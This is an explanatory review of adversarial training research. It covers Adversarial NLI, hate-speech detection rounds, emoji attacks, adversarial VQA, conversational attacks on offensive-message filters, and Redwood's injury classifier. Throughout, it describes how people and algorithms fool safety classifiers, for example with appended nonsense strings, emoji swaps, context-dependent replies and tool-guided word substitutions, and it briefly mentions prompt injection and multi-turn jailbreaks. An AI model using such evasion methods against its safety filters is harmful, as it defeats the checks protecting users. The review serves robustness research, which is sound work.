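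The cost per example is also unlikely to stay constant. Kiela and colleagues expect it to rise over successive rounds as models become harder to fool, and the time per confirmed failure in *Adversarial NLI* did rise. *Models in the Loop* (2021), a study of question answering, also found that standard collection took less time per example than adversarial collection, but models trained on its adversarial data performed considerably better overall across its evaluations. The training sets were fairly small, though. The question writers earned a bonus for beating the model and could also submit questions it answered correctly, which is cheaper than accepting only questions that beat it.

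Scale is a greater obstacle than time. A round took about 24 hours, so twenty would take roughly three weeks. But giving 1,000 passages the same treatment as these ten would require 1.1 million hypotheses per arm, more than twice the size of MultiNLI, and 1,000 passages is still a tiny sample of what people write. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting many attacks on a few texts and spreading them across many texts. The experiment shows what the first option achieves, but the results on HANS and MNLI-mismatched are a reason to be wary of it.

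### Later studies replaced the writers

In 2022, Shirali and colleagues knew of no study with more than twenty rounds. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a longer one with human writers. Researchers have run more rounds with automated attacks, where an extra round takes only computing time.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers for between 5 and 60 rounds, with the smallest models getting the most. In each round, an algorithm searched for short strings of nonsense that made the current model fail when added to the end of an input. Training brought the attack success rate below 5% for models of every size, and it also protected them against a weaker algorithm that added text at the end. When the researchers moved the string to a point 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their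 protection. When they put it at the start, no model was reliably protected.

Over twenty rounds, people get bored, run out of ideas and try something else, but an algorithm may not. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It found that automated attackers with more successes didn't reliably produce better-protected models, probably because the extra successes repeated a few strategies in different words.

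OpenAI now trains attackers and defenders together, so that the target changes continually instead of once a day. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the twenty-round study, reports that the company has used such attackers in training each production model since GPT-5.2. The paper's explanation is that models quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited set of attacks. But in early experiments, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks even as that defender improved. The researchers got more varied attacks by making the attacker face many defenders with different weaknesses.

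## Results on expert-written challenge sets

Training on crowdsourced attacks has improved models on some challenge sets and made almost no difference on others. On HANS, for example, twenty rounds of attacks brought no gain. The clearest improvements came on skills that appeared often in the attacks or that annotators were instructed to cover.

### Stress tests for inference

Nie and colleagues tested their models on SNLI-Hard and on stress tests. SNLI-Hard contains the SNLI test examples that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis, so the clues that crowdworkers leave in their wording are of little use on it. Naik and colleagues published the stress tests in 2018, using simple rules to produce many examples that share one difficulty. The antonym test swaps a word for its opposite, and the numerical test requires reasoning about quantities. The negation, word-overlap and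 length tests add an irrelevant phrase, such as "and false is not true", to ordinary examples to see whether it distracts the model. The spelling test adds typing errors.

The table compares RoBERTa trained on three ordinary datasets (SNLI, MultiNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER) with RoBERTa trained on those plus all three rounds of Adversarial NLI. The first column of scores shows the results of older models, taken from the papers that introduced the tests.

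| Test | Older model | RoBERTa, ordinary data | RoBERTa, adversarial data added | Change from adding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical reasoning | 28.8 | 62.1 | 80.6 | +18.5 |
| Antonyms | 14.4 | 81.6 | 85.9 | +4.3 |
| Length | 58.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 | +0.4 |
| Negation | 48.8 | 61.9 | 62.2 | +0.3 |
| SNLI-Hard | 72.7 | 84.5 | 84.7 | +0.2 |
| Spelling | 58.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 | +0.1 |
| Word overlap | 50.0 | 67.9 | 67.4 | −0.5 |

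Most of the stress tests have a second version based on other kinds of text. The pattern is the same in these versions, with a gain of 4.9 points on antonyms and none on negation.

The paper says that the adversarial data appears particularly useful for antonyms, numerical reasoning, negation and word overlap, but the scores support this only for antonyms and numerical reasoning. RoBERTa did beat the older model by 13 points on negation and 18 on word overlap, but without any adversarial data.

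The SNLI-Hard result offers little evidence that training on adversarial examples makes models rely less on superficial clues. RoBERTa scored 92.7% on the whole SNLI test set without the adversarial data and 92.6% with it. Its score on the hard examples was 8.2 points lower without the data and 7.9 points lower with it. Some of that gap may exist because the examples really are harder, but there was room for a larger improvement.

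Before testing, Nie and colleagues tuned the models on each test's own development set, to allow for differences between the tests and the training data. They don't explain whether this meant further training or only choosing settings. Either way, the tests were not entirely unseen, so the scores are probably higher than they would be without tuning. Both versions of RoBERTa had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is still informative.

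The adversarial version had about 163,000 extra training examples, and no version had the same number of extra ordinary ones. SNLI and MultiNLI already supply 943,000 examples, so more of the same would probably have changed little, but more ordinary examples about numbers might have helped on the numerical test.

### What the writers wrote about

Nie and colleagues also had 500 successful attacks from each round labelled by type of inference. Numerical reasoning appeared in 38% of the first-round sample, 32% of the second and 10% of the third. (The paper's text gives 17% for the third round, but its reported average of 27% is consistent only with 10%.) The third round supplied more than 60% of the training data, so if each round's training examples had the same mix as its sample, about 19% of all training examples, or roughly 31,000, involved numerical reasoning.

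A simpler count, of words in the hypotheses, allows a comparison with ordinary data.

| Dataset | Hypotheses with a number | Hypotheses with a negation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 4% | 1% |
| MultiNLI | 8–9% | 16% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 30% | 6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 27% | 10% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 15% | 14% |

The adversarial data thus gave RoBERTa much more practice with numbers than ordinary data did, but no more practice with negation than MultiNLI did. This fits the stress-test results well, but it is only a correlation across a few skills. The negation test also mainly measures whether a model can ignore an irrelevant phrase, so more practice with meaningful negations might not have helped.

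The passages may also have led people to write about numbers. In the first two rounds, over 70% of the passages contained a number, compared with about 16% in MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues point out that most Wikipedia articles give dates in their first line and that writers seem to have built their hypotheses around those dates. People might have done the same with these passages even if they weren't trying to fool a model. The randomised trial by Kaushik and colleagues gives only weak evidence that attacking a model makes people write more about numbers.

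Even so, the 18.5-point gain is good evidence that a skill learned from attacks can carry over to examples made in a very different way. A set of rules generated the examples in the numerical test, and nobody selected them for having fooled RoBERTa.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports a similar result in question answering, using CheckList, a collection of small tests for individual skills. Models trained on SQuAD alone struggled to tell professions from nationalities and to handle negation in questions. Adding 30,000 human-written adversarial questions to the training data enabled models to learn both skills. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and the baseline again had no extra training data.

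### Four rounds of hate speech

The largest improvement on a challenge set is in hate-speech detection. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) based the 29 tests in *HateCheck*, which contain 3,728 cases, on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, such as threats, slurs and deliberately misspelt abuse. The other eleven contain harmless statements with similar wording, such as "I love immigrants" to contrast with "I hate immigrants".

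The systems of the time mostly failed on the harmless contrasts. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google, recognised every direct threat but correctly classified only 3.8% of statements that negated a hateful one, such as "No [group] deserves to die". It scored 15.6% on statements that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Perspective seems to have reacted to hostile words largely regardless of how people used them.

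Vidgen and colleagues tested the target model from each of their four rounds on HateCheck. The first, trained only on existing datasets, scored 60%, and the fourth, which was also trained on three rounds of new data, scored 95%. The second model, trained on one round of new data, caught 91% of the hateful cases but classified only 67% of the harmless ones correctly, a lower share than the first model. The first round's data was 65% hateful, so the model may have become quicker to call things hateful. The fourth model classified 95% of hateful cases and 93% of harmless ones correctly.

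From the second round on, the annotators also made small edits to their entries to reverse the label, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. These edited entries made up half the data in those rounds, and the annotators wrote them without seeing the model's answers. The model improved on harmless cases only after the edited entries were introduced, so the pairs of original and edited entries may have contributed as much to the improvement as the attacks did.

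HateCheck may also have been familiar to these models. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave the annotators 22 suggested strategies, including counter-speech that quotes hate, harmless swearing, insults aimed at objects and words with spaces between the letters. HateCheck tests all of these. In a rough comparison of the two lists, seven of HateCheck's eleven tests of harmless content closely match one of the strategies. The two projects also shared two authors. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and found 21 entries in their data that matched HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation. Those entries are too few to explain a rise of 35 points, but the shared strategies could explain much of it.

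Vidgen and colleagues don't break the scores down by test, but *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* does so for a German version of HateCheck. Adding all four rounds of German attacks raised the model's overall F1 by 18 to 20 points on both that suite and held-out attacks, but slightly lowered its score on ordinary web data. Very little of the gain came from recognising open hate. The model had started above 92% on nine tests of explicit insults, threats, slurs and similar content, and those scores moved by at most 5 points. Its score on implicit insults rose from 74.5% to 90.4%. The rest of the improvement must have come from other tests, presumably mostly the harmless contrasts.

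In the same study, adding different kinds of examples raised accuracy on some tests and lowered it on others. These changes seem to reflect how readily the model calls something hateful more than skills gained or lost. In the experiment with 800-example samples, adding newspaper sentences that the model had wrongly flagged, almost all of them harmless, cut accuracy on direct threats from 93.6% to 66.5%. Adding examples from the round that focused on label-reversing edits instead cut it to 55.7%. Adding examples translated from the English attacks, most of them hateful, raised accuracy on implicit insults to 97.9%. When the researchers added all the rounds together, accuracy on direct threats returned to its original level.

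### The same insults in emoji

Vidgen and colleagues note that a high score on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks certain weaknesses. A model trained on all four rounds of the English attacks scored 95.6% on HateCheck. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the same model on 3,930 short statements designed around emoji, and it was 77.9% accurate. It recognised only 33% of the hateful statements when an emoji replaced the name of the group under attack, and 3% when a second emoji also replaced the verb or the insult. It scored 93% on versions of the statements without emoji.

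After training on four rounds of attacks, the model could therefore recognise these insults in words but not in emoji. Part of the reason is probably that it hadn't learned what the emoji meant. Kirk and colleagues point out that the text used to pretrain the underlying model, DeBERTa, is likely to have contained few of them.

One round of about 2,000 new entries containing emoji fixed most of this. The score on the emoji suite rose to 87.9%, and accuracy on statements with an emoji in place of the group's name rose to 83%. Performance on HateCheck held steady at 96.1%. Two more rounds brought no further gain on the emoji suite. The fix took only one round, but someone first had to notice the weakness and ask for attacks that exploited it.

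### Small gains on images

The evidence from images is weaker still. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) collected three rounds of questions from people trying to fool such models, who needed fewer than two attempts on average to succeed. They then trained a model called UNITER on an ordinary dataset plus the 142,000 training questions, and tested it on benchmarks that other researchers had designed to expose particular weaknesses.

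| Benchmark | Ordinary data | Adversarial data added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded questions | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Logical combinations of questions, first set | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Logical combinations of questions, second set | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Reasoning question and its simpler sub-question both right | 56.8 | 57.9 |
| Inconsistent answers after image edits, first set (lower is better) | 40.0 | 38.4 |
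| Inconsistent answers after image edits, second set (lower is better) | 8.4 | 8.4 |

According to the abstract, the data can "effectively boost" performance on other benchmarks. Five of the six results did improve, but by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, and the baseline used no extra data.

Training on all three rounds raised UNITER's accuracy on held-out attacks only from 18.8% to 24.1%, so it had learned little that could transfer to unfamiliar attacks. About 30% of a sample of the attacks were counting questions, slightly more than the average share of numerical attacks in Adversarial NLI, so training on many counting questions evidently isn't enough. Many of the later ones involved small or partly hidden objects, and more such questions may not help a model that can't detect the objects.

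### Progress without the adversarial data

General-purpose models now do as well on HateCheck as the models trained on four rounds of attacks. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026, giving them only written instructions. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their scores on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with about 94% for Vidgen and colleagues' fourth target model.

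Some much larger general models did not reach this level straight away. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested Llama-3 with several definitions of hate speech in the prompt. On average, the model misclassified 94% of the statements that quote hate to condemn it, a higher error rate than Perspective had in 2020, and 80% of those that condemn hate without quoting it. Years earlier, targeted data had enabled Vidgen and colleagues' version of RoBERTa, with only 125 million parameters, to classify 93% of all harmless cases correctly.

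It is hard to tell what closed the gap. The newer models may be better at following the instructions or understanding the text. Their developers may also have trained them on attacks of their own. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so its cases could also be in the training data.

The high averages also hide some persistent failures. One of the four models, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. The gap remained when Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex. Röttger and colleagues had found a similar bias in BERT models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that the moderation model WildGuard flagged every example of a slur reclaimed by the group it targets, a type of harmless use that HateCheck includes. The English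 results don't necessarily hold in other languages. In one set of results from *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which adapts the tests to Southeast Asian languages, eleven of twelve models recognised less than half of the hate expressed through slurs.

For natural language inference, the stress-test table is still the best evidence of where the progress came from. The final RoBERTa scored 51.8 points higher than the older model on numerical reasoning, and the adversarial data accounts for 18.5 of those points, or 36%. It accounts for 6% of the rise on antonyms and almost none of the rise on the other tests. Most of the progress came from better pretrained models, a larger amount of ordinary training data, and tuning that the older models had not received. The choice of pretrained model could matter as much as the adversarial data. With the same adversarial data, BERT scored 65.8% on numerical reasoning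 and XLNet scored 85.4%, a difference of nearly 20 points.

Published scores for models from 2025 and 2026 on the stress tests, SNLI-Hard and Adversarial VQA are hard to find. To separate the effect of scale from that of adversarial data, researchers would need to train several sizes of the same model with and without that data, and compare them on one challenge set. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have done this. If the gain on numerical reasoning disappeared in the larger models, that would suggest that scale alone provides the same benefit as the adversarial data.

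## New human attacks after training on old ones

Unlike a fixed challenge set, attackers can change their methods after a model is retrained. The protection from training on old attacks transferred almost completely to attacks written against a different model when neither target model had been trained on attacks. It transferred much less to attacks written against a retrained model, and poorly to attacks in a new format such as a conversation.

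### From one round to the next

Adversarial NLI was collected in three rounds, so a model can be trained on early attacks and tested on later ones. BERT is the best model for this, because RoBERTa was the target in rounds two and three. Nie and colleagues started with a BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and added the adversarial rounds to its training data one at a time.

| BERT's training data | Accuracy on round 2 | Accuracy on round 3 |
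| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary data only | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Round 1 added | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 added | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| All three rounds added | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Training on round one raised BERT's accuracy by 3.7 points on round two and 0.5 points on round three, but its accuracy on both was still no better than blind guessing, which would score about 33%. Adding a round's own training data raised accuracy on that round much more, by 12.6 points on round two and 12.7 on round three.

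Some of that difference comes from quantity. Round one supplied about 17,000 training examples, round two 45,000 and round three 100,000. But the first two rounds together raised BERT's score on round three by only 4.6 points, just enough to match guessing. Round three also introduced news, fiction, court transcripts and other new kinds of text, so BERT faced unfamiliar passages as well as unfamiliar attacks. Round two doesn't have this problem, since its passages came from the same source as round one's.

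Even the gains from a round's own data may not reflect better inference. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on all the data but gave it only the hypotheses, not the premises. It scored 46.3% on round two and 42.8% on round three, just 2.6 and 1.6 points below the version given both. Nie and colleagues argue that these tests are too hard for the models, but clues in the wording of the hypotheses could account for most of RoBERTa's improvement on them. On round one, by contrast, adding the premises raised accuracy from 49.7% to 73.8%.

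Training also helped more on examples by writers whose work was in the training data. Some test examples came from people who had contributed nothing to that data. Training on the three rounds of attacks raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 16.0 points on these examples and by 20.9 points on the whole test. Nie and colleagues call the difference between the two sets of scores negligible, but the gain was nearly a quarter smaller for new writers. The whole test includes the new writers' examples, so the difference in gains between new and familiar writers must be even larger.

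Much larger models have since done better on round three without this kind of training. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave six pretrained Llama and Mistral models a few solved examples in the prompt. The larger models far outscored a fine-tuned BERT, although none exceeded 70%. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and had no instruction training, so current systems presumably score higher. Madaan and colleagues found no sign that leaked test data had inflated the scores, but their check was weak because nearly every example in this dataset shares a phrase with the pretraining text.

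### Attacks on a different model

Bartolo and colleagues collected their attacks in parallel rather than in successive rounds. Their writers tried to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, question-answering models trained only on SQuAD. The researchers kept only the questions that fooled the model, with 10,000 training questions for each of the three, and compared these sets with 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows BERT's exact-match (EM) scores after training on each set.

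| BERT's training questions | Ordinary SQuAD test | Test that fooled BiDAF | Test that fooled BERT | Test that fooled RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SQuAD | 69.4 | 35.1 | 15.6 | 11.9 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 66.5 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Fooled BERT | 61.2 | 42.9 | 37.4 | 29.3 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 57.0 | 37.0 | 34.8 | 30.5 |

The questions in the last column targeted RoBERTa, not BERT, so BERT's scores there are fairly easy to interpret. Training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised BERT's EM from 11.9 to 30.6, and training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa raised it to 30.5. Attacks on BiDAF were thus just as useful as attacks on the model the test targeted. RoBERTa showed the same pattern on the questions that had fooled BERT. Its EM was 20.8 after ordinary training, 40.0 after training on attacks against BiDAF and 38.4 after training on attacks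 against BERT.

Training on the attacks also lowered scores on ordinary SQuAD questions. BERT's score fell by 2.9 points after training on attacks against BiDAF and by 12.4 points after training on attacks against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the questions differ more from ordinary ones when the model under attack is stronger.

Combining the attacks with the full SQuAD training set removed this loss. BERT scored 74.8 on ordinary questions after training on SQuAD alone, and between 75.1 and 75.3 with any of the three sets of attacks added. Its EM on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa rose from 17.3 to 32.9 with attacks on BiDAF, and to 36.6 with attacks on RoBERTa. In this more realistic set-up, attacks on RoBERTa had a small advantage over attacks on BiDAF.

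Results on Natural Questions were also better than one would expect from the randomised trial by Kaushik and colleagues. BERT had an EM of 54.2 after training on attacks against BiDAF, compared with 52.9 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions. After training on attacks against RoBERTa, its EM was only 45.8. The comparison is less controlled than the trial because different people wrote the SQuAD questions several years earlier.

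A model also has to be able to learn from the attacks. After BiDAF was trained on 10,000 questions of the kind that had fooled it, its exact-match score on held-out questions of that kind was only 5.3, compared with 7.1 after training on ordinary questions. Its score on the ordinary SQuAD test fell from 40.9 to 11.5.

### Why later rounds are harder

None of Bartolo and colleagues' target models had trained on attacks, which probably explains much of the contrast between these results and Adversarial NLI. Writers could use the same tricks on all three models, and the resulting questions do look alike. They differ a good deal from SQuAD's questions, but only slightly more when the target model was stronger. In SQuAD, the longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words, compared with 2.2 in the attacks on BiDAF, 2.1 in those on BERT and 2.0 in those on RoBERTa.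 All three sets also have fewer "when" and "how" questions than SQuAD.

In round two of Adversarial NLI, the writers attacked a RoBERTa model that had already been trained on round one. The test set contained only examples that this model got wrong, so it excluded attacks that round one had taught the model to handle. Other models trained on round one were therefore likely to do badly too, even if they had learned something useful. The result understates what models learn from such training, but it is more realistic as a measure of protection, because real attackers also face the retrained model and can drop tricks that no longer work.

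How people collect the attacks also matters. Vidgen and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa on single rounds of their hate-speech data and tested each copy on the other rounds. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for hateful entries and the F1 for harmless ones.

| RoBERTa's training data | Score on round 3 | Score on round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing datasets | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 only | 47.7 | 52.4 |
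| Round 2 only | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 77.2 | 69.6 |

Training on round one barely prepared the model for later attacks, and round one alone was worse training data than the existing datasets. Round two prepared the model better than the later rounds' own data did. Each round had roughly 10,000 entries, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from round two's more balanced labels and from the suggested strategies and label-reversing edits that began in that round.

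Some of round two's advantage must come from its resemblance to the later rounds, because edited entries also make up half of those. These tests also include entries that failed to fool the target model, so they are less adversarial than the Adversarial NLI tests. Even so, the benefit of training on a single well-designed round can evidently transfer to later ones. The German hate-speech study, *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, also found that the method mattered, since rounds of manually written examples helped more than other rounds when the amount of data was held constant.

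### Tests that are unfair to the target's relatives

Choosing test examples that one model fails on also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose three equally good models each fail on 10% of all possible questions, and a test contains only questions the first one fails. If the second model is similar to the first and shares 80% of its failures, it will score 20%. If the third is less similar and shares only 40%, it will score 60%. The 40-point gap between them comes entirely from how closely each resembles the first model.

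Phang and colleagues found signs of this in Adversarial NLI. They trained a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on all three rounds. On rounds two and three, most models scored around chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-large, the target model, scored well below chance.

Phang and colleagues found more evidence using AFLite, an algorithm that selects hard examples from an existing dataset without human attackers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, discards the examples these classifiers usually get right, and repeats the process on the rest. The researchers filtered the data with each of 18 models' representations in turn and ranked all 18 models on the examples that remained. Almost every model fell several places when its own representations were used for filtering, and none rose. The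 exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

Strong filters also made the rankings unreliable for other reasons. On MultiNLI, filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model left no model with an accuracy above 45%, so a few answers could change their order. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the surviving examples, so some may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Human attacks aren't produced by filtering, and verification should catch many bad labels, but these examples are also selected because a model got them wrong.

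A model remains at a disadvantage on attacks written against it, even after training on such attacks. After training on the same ordinary and adversarial data, XLNet scored 6.2 points below RoBERTa on round one of Adversarial NLI, which targeted neither of them. On rounds two and three, which targeted RoBERTa, XLNet led by 1.8 and 3.9 points. The ranking also reversed in question answering. After training on SQuAD and all three sets of attacks, RoBERTa beat BERT by 3.0 exact-match points on the questions that had fooled BERT, but lost by 1.4 on those that had fooled RoBERTa. A developer who tests only the retrained target on such attacks could therefore underestimate how much the same data would help an unrelated model.

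### From single messages to conversations

The attacks so far kept the same basic format as the training data, but Dinan and colleagues changed it. Their workers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. From round two on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest retrained one. The average score fell from 4.56 in round one to 2.56 in round two and 1.6 in round three.

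Training on early attacks gave some protection against later ones in this format. On the round-three test, the classifier trained on round one had an F1 of 32.1, while one trained on the same number of standard messages had 12.3. Training on three times as many standard messages raised F1 only to 13.7. The test contained 100 offensive messages and 900 harmless ones. The published precision and recall imply that the round-one classifier caught 22 of the offensive messages and wrongly flagged 15 harmless ones, while the classifier trained on the same number of standard messages caught 7 and wrongly flagged 7. Even the round-one classifier therefore missed most of the attacks. The harmless messages were friendly small talk, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms on harmless messages that are harder to classify.

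Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. The average score rose to 2.89, even though the classifier had trained on one more round of attacks than the one in round three. Workers no longer needed to write anything offensive by itself. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless unless it answers "Should I hurt myself?" In one attack, a person mentions working at a gas station, and the other tells them they need to follow their dream of not working at one. The conversational attacks were also shorter, averaging 37 characters compared with 46 in round three.

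The old classifier had learned to judge single messages, so more training on single messages would not have taught it to use a conversation. But the lack of context explains only part of its failure. After training on the new attacks, a BERT classifier had an F1 of 66.4 when it saw the conversation and 59.0 when it saw only the reply. Wording alone must therefore have been enough to tell many of the replies from harmless chat, yet the old classifier missed them.

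Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) changed the format further in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Crowdworkers tried to provoke offensive replies from chatbots in 14-turn conversations, and a separate classifier then judged the messages from both sides. The workers were targeting the chatbots, not this classifier, so the target-model problem doesn't arise. A classifier whose training data included the single-message attacks from Dinan and colleagues had an F1 of 85.9 on held-out attacks of that kind and 60.7 on the new conversations.

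The drop is worse than it looks, because F1 depends on how common offensive messages are. If a share q of messages is offensive, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of q and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2q / (1 + q).

About 10% of the single messages were offensive, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 18. In the conversations the share was 36%, so it would score 53. The trained classifier beat that baseline by 68 points on familiar attacks but by only about 7 on new ones.

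Adding the new conversations to the training data raised F1 on them to 80.8, or to 78.3 if the classifier saw only one message at a time. So missing context explains at most a small part of the original failure. Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial nature of the new data mattered most. But they had no comparable set of ordinary chatbot conversations, and exposure to how people and bots talk in this setting would explain the gain just as well.

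The study also didn't test the new conversations on a classifier trained without the old attacks, so we can't calculate how much the old attacks helped. The chatbot gave acceptable replies 55% of the time without a filter, 87.2% with a classifier trained on the old attacks as the filter, and 94.4% with the one trained on the new conversations. The chatbot changed the subject whenever the filter flagged a message, so a filter that flagged too much would also score well on this measure. Multi-turn jailbreaks of current chat models exploit a similar gap between single messages and whole conversations.

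Emoji caused a comparable setback in hate-speech detection. In the fourth round of text attacks, 27.7% of the annotators' entries fooled the model. When Kirk and colleagues asked annotators to include emoji, the share rose to over 60%, higher than in the first text round. The first retraining cut the share by 24 points, and the second cut it by only one more. On held-out test entries, the first retraining raised F1 from 49.0 to 76.9 for emoji attacks and left it almost unchanged for text attacks, at 83.7.

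## Human attackers with software tools

The attackers described so far were guided only by the target model's answers and scores. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, gave its attackers software that showed which words most affected the model's output and suggested replacements. Training a classifier on attacks written without it gave some protection against people using the software, and training on all the attacks collected doubled the time these attackers needed for each success. The researchers later suspected that much of this gain came from the classifier recognising the attacks.

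### A filter for injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a system meant to continue stories without injuring any characters. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and proposes a fourth. A classifier scores how likely it is that a character is injured in the new sentence, and rejects the sentence if the score is above a threshold. The language model keeps proposing sentences until the classifier accepts one or has rejected 100. Injuries stood in for catastrophic actions that a future AI system must never take, so the aim was to eliminate failures altogether.

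A sentence counts as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or shows that an existing injury is worse than it seemed. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death also count. No program could apply this definition reliably, so people labelled all the data.

The baseline classifier was a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters. The researchers trained it on ordinary examples, which were excerpts from real stories with continuations by the language model. People could easily fool it, and the researchers collected attacks in three stages.

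In the first stage, contractors wrote both the excerpt and its continuation while watching the classifier's score. They could submit an example once the score fell below 5%, if they believed it still described an injury. In the second stage, GPT-3 rewrote these attacks with new names and details, and the researchers kept only the versions that the classifier accepted. This took little human time because people can check an example much faster than they can invent one. However, most of the paraphrases contained no injury.

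Contractors first used the software in the third stage. A contractor began with an ordinary example that contained an injury, and the software highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. When the contractor clicked on a word, the software showed plausible replacements from another language model, starting with those that lowered the score most. The software couldn't check whether a change removed the injury, so the contractor had to choose changes that kept it and still misled the classifier.

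| Training data | Examples | Share labelled injurious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% |
| Machine paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

Ziegler and colleagues then trained four classifiers. The first trained only on ordinary data, the second also on the manual attacks, the third also on the paraphrases, and the fourth on all the attacks. Whenever the researchers added attacks, they removed the same number of ordinary examples at random, so all four classifiers trained on 166,210 examples. Many studies of adversarial data lack a baseline of equal size.

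The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the attacks contain injuries more often than the ordinary examples they replaced. The final classifier trained on about 21,000 different injurious examples and the baseline on roughly 17,000. The researchers repeated injurious examples during training to balance the two labels, but this added no new ones. Some of the gain might therefore have come from the extra injurious examples, rather than from their being written as attacks.

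### Slower attacks

Contractors then used the software to write new attacks against each of the four classifiers. Each day, the researchers assigned them a classifier at random without telling them which it was, and other people checked that the successful examples contained injuries. The average time per success is the total time spent on a classifier divided by the number of successes against it. This measure avoids the problem of target models that start at zero, because every classifier faced new attacks written against it.

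Each successive classifier took longer to fool. The middle two had not been trained on any tool-assisted rewrites, so their improvement is evidence that training on unaided attacks also helps against tool-assisted ones. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the different attacks have some "shared surface area".

The size of this transfer is less certain. The paper gives exact times only for the baseline (13 minutes) and the final classifier (26 minutes). The times for the two middle classifiers fall between these, so transfer accounts for only part of the doubling. The rest came after training on tool-assisted rewrites themselves. In an informal trial, one contractor using the software needed 20 minutes per success against a classifier trained on manual attacks and paraphrases. This suggests that transfer accounts for roughly half of the gain, but the trial involved only one person and used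 a more lenient threshold than the main test.

Luck may also have affected the differences between neighbouring classifiers. The researchers trained 25 versions of each and chose the one that missed the fewest injuries on validation data, so contractors attacked only one version per stage. The two middle classifiers also rejected slightly more harmless sentences in ordinary text than the baseline did (27.0% and 27.8%, compared with 25.5%). A classifier that rejects more of everything will be harder to fool even if it has learned nothing about attacks. This problem doesn't affect the final classifier, which rejected only 24.5%.

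Ziegler and colleagues also timed contractors attacking the baseline and the final classifier without the software. The table shows the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | With the software | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 13 (12–14) | 20 (16–24) |
| Final | 26 (24–29) | 44 (31–67) |

Full training thus slowed unaided attackers by a factor of 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.5), about as much as it slowed attackers with the software. This is not a clean test of transfer, because the final classifier had trained on both kinds of attack.

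The times also suggest that tool-assisted attacks were not very different in strength from unaided ones. In the larger comparison, contractors using the software were only 1.5 times as fast against the baseline classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the final one. In the informal trial, the software appeared to make the contractor about ten times as fast, because the contractor had only one success in three and a half hours without it. Contractors found the work much more frustrating without the software.

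Whether a doubling is a good result depends on what the classifier is for. It might discourage a casual attacker. But the project aimed to make failures nearly impossible to find, and at 26 minutes per success, one contractor could still find more than two an hour.

### Little room to improve on ordinary text

The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. They used the same strict thresholds as in the timed attacks, rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. These thresholds already made the baseline very reliable.

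| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 |
| Manual attacks added | 3 | 4.9 |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 3.4 |
| Final | 2 | 2.2 |

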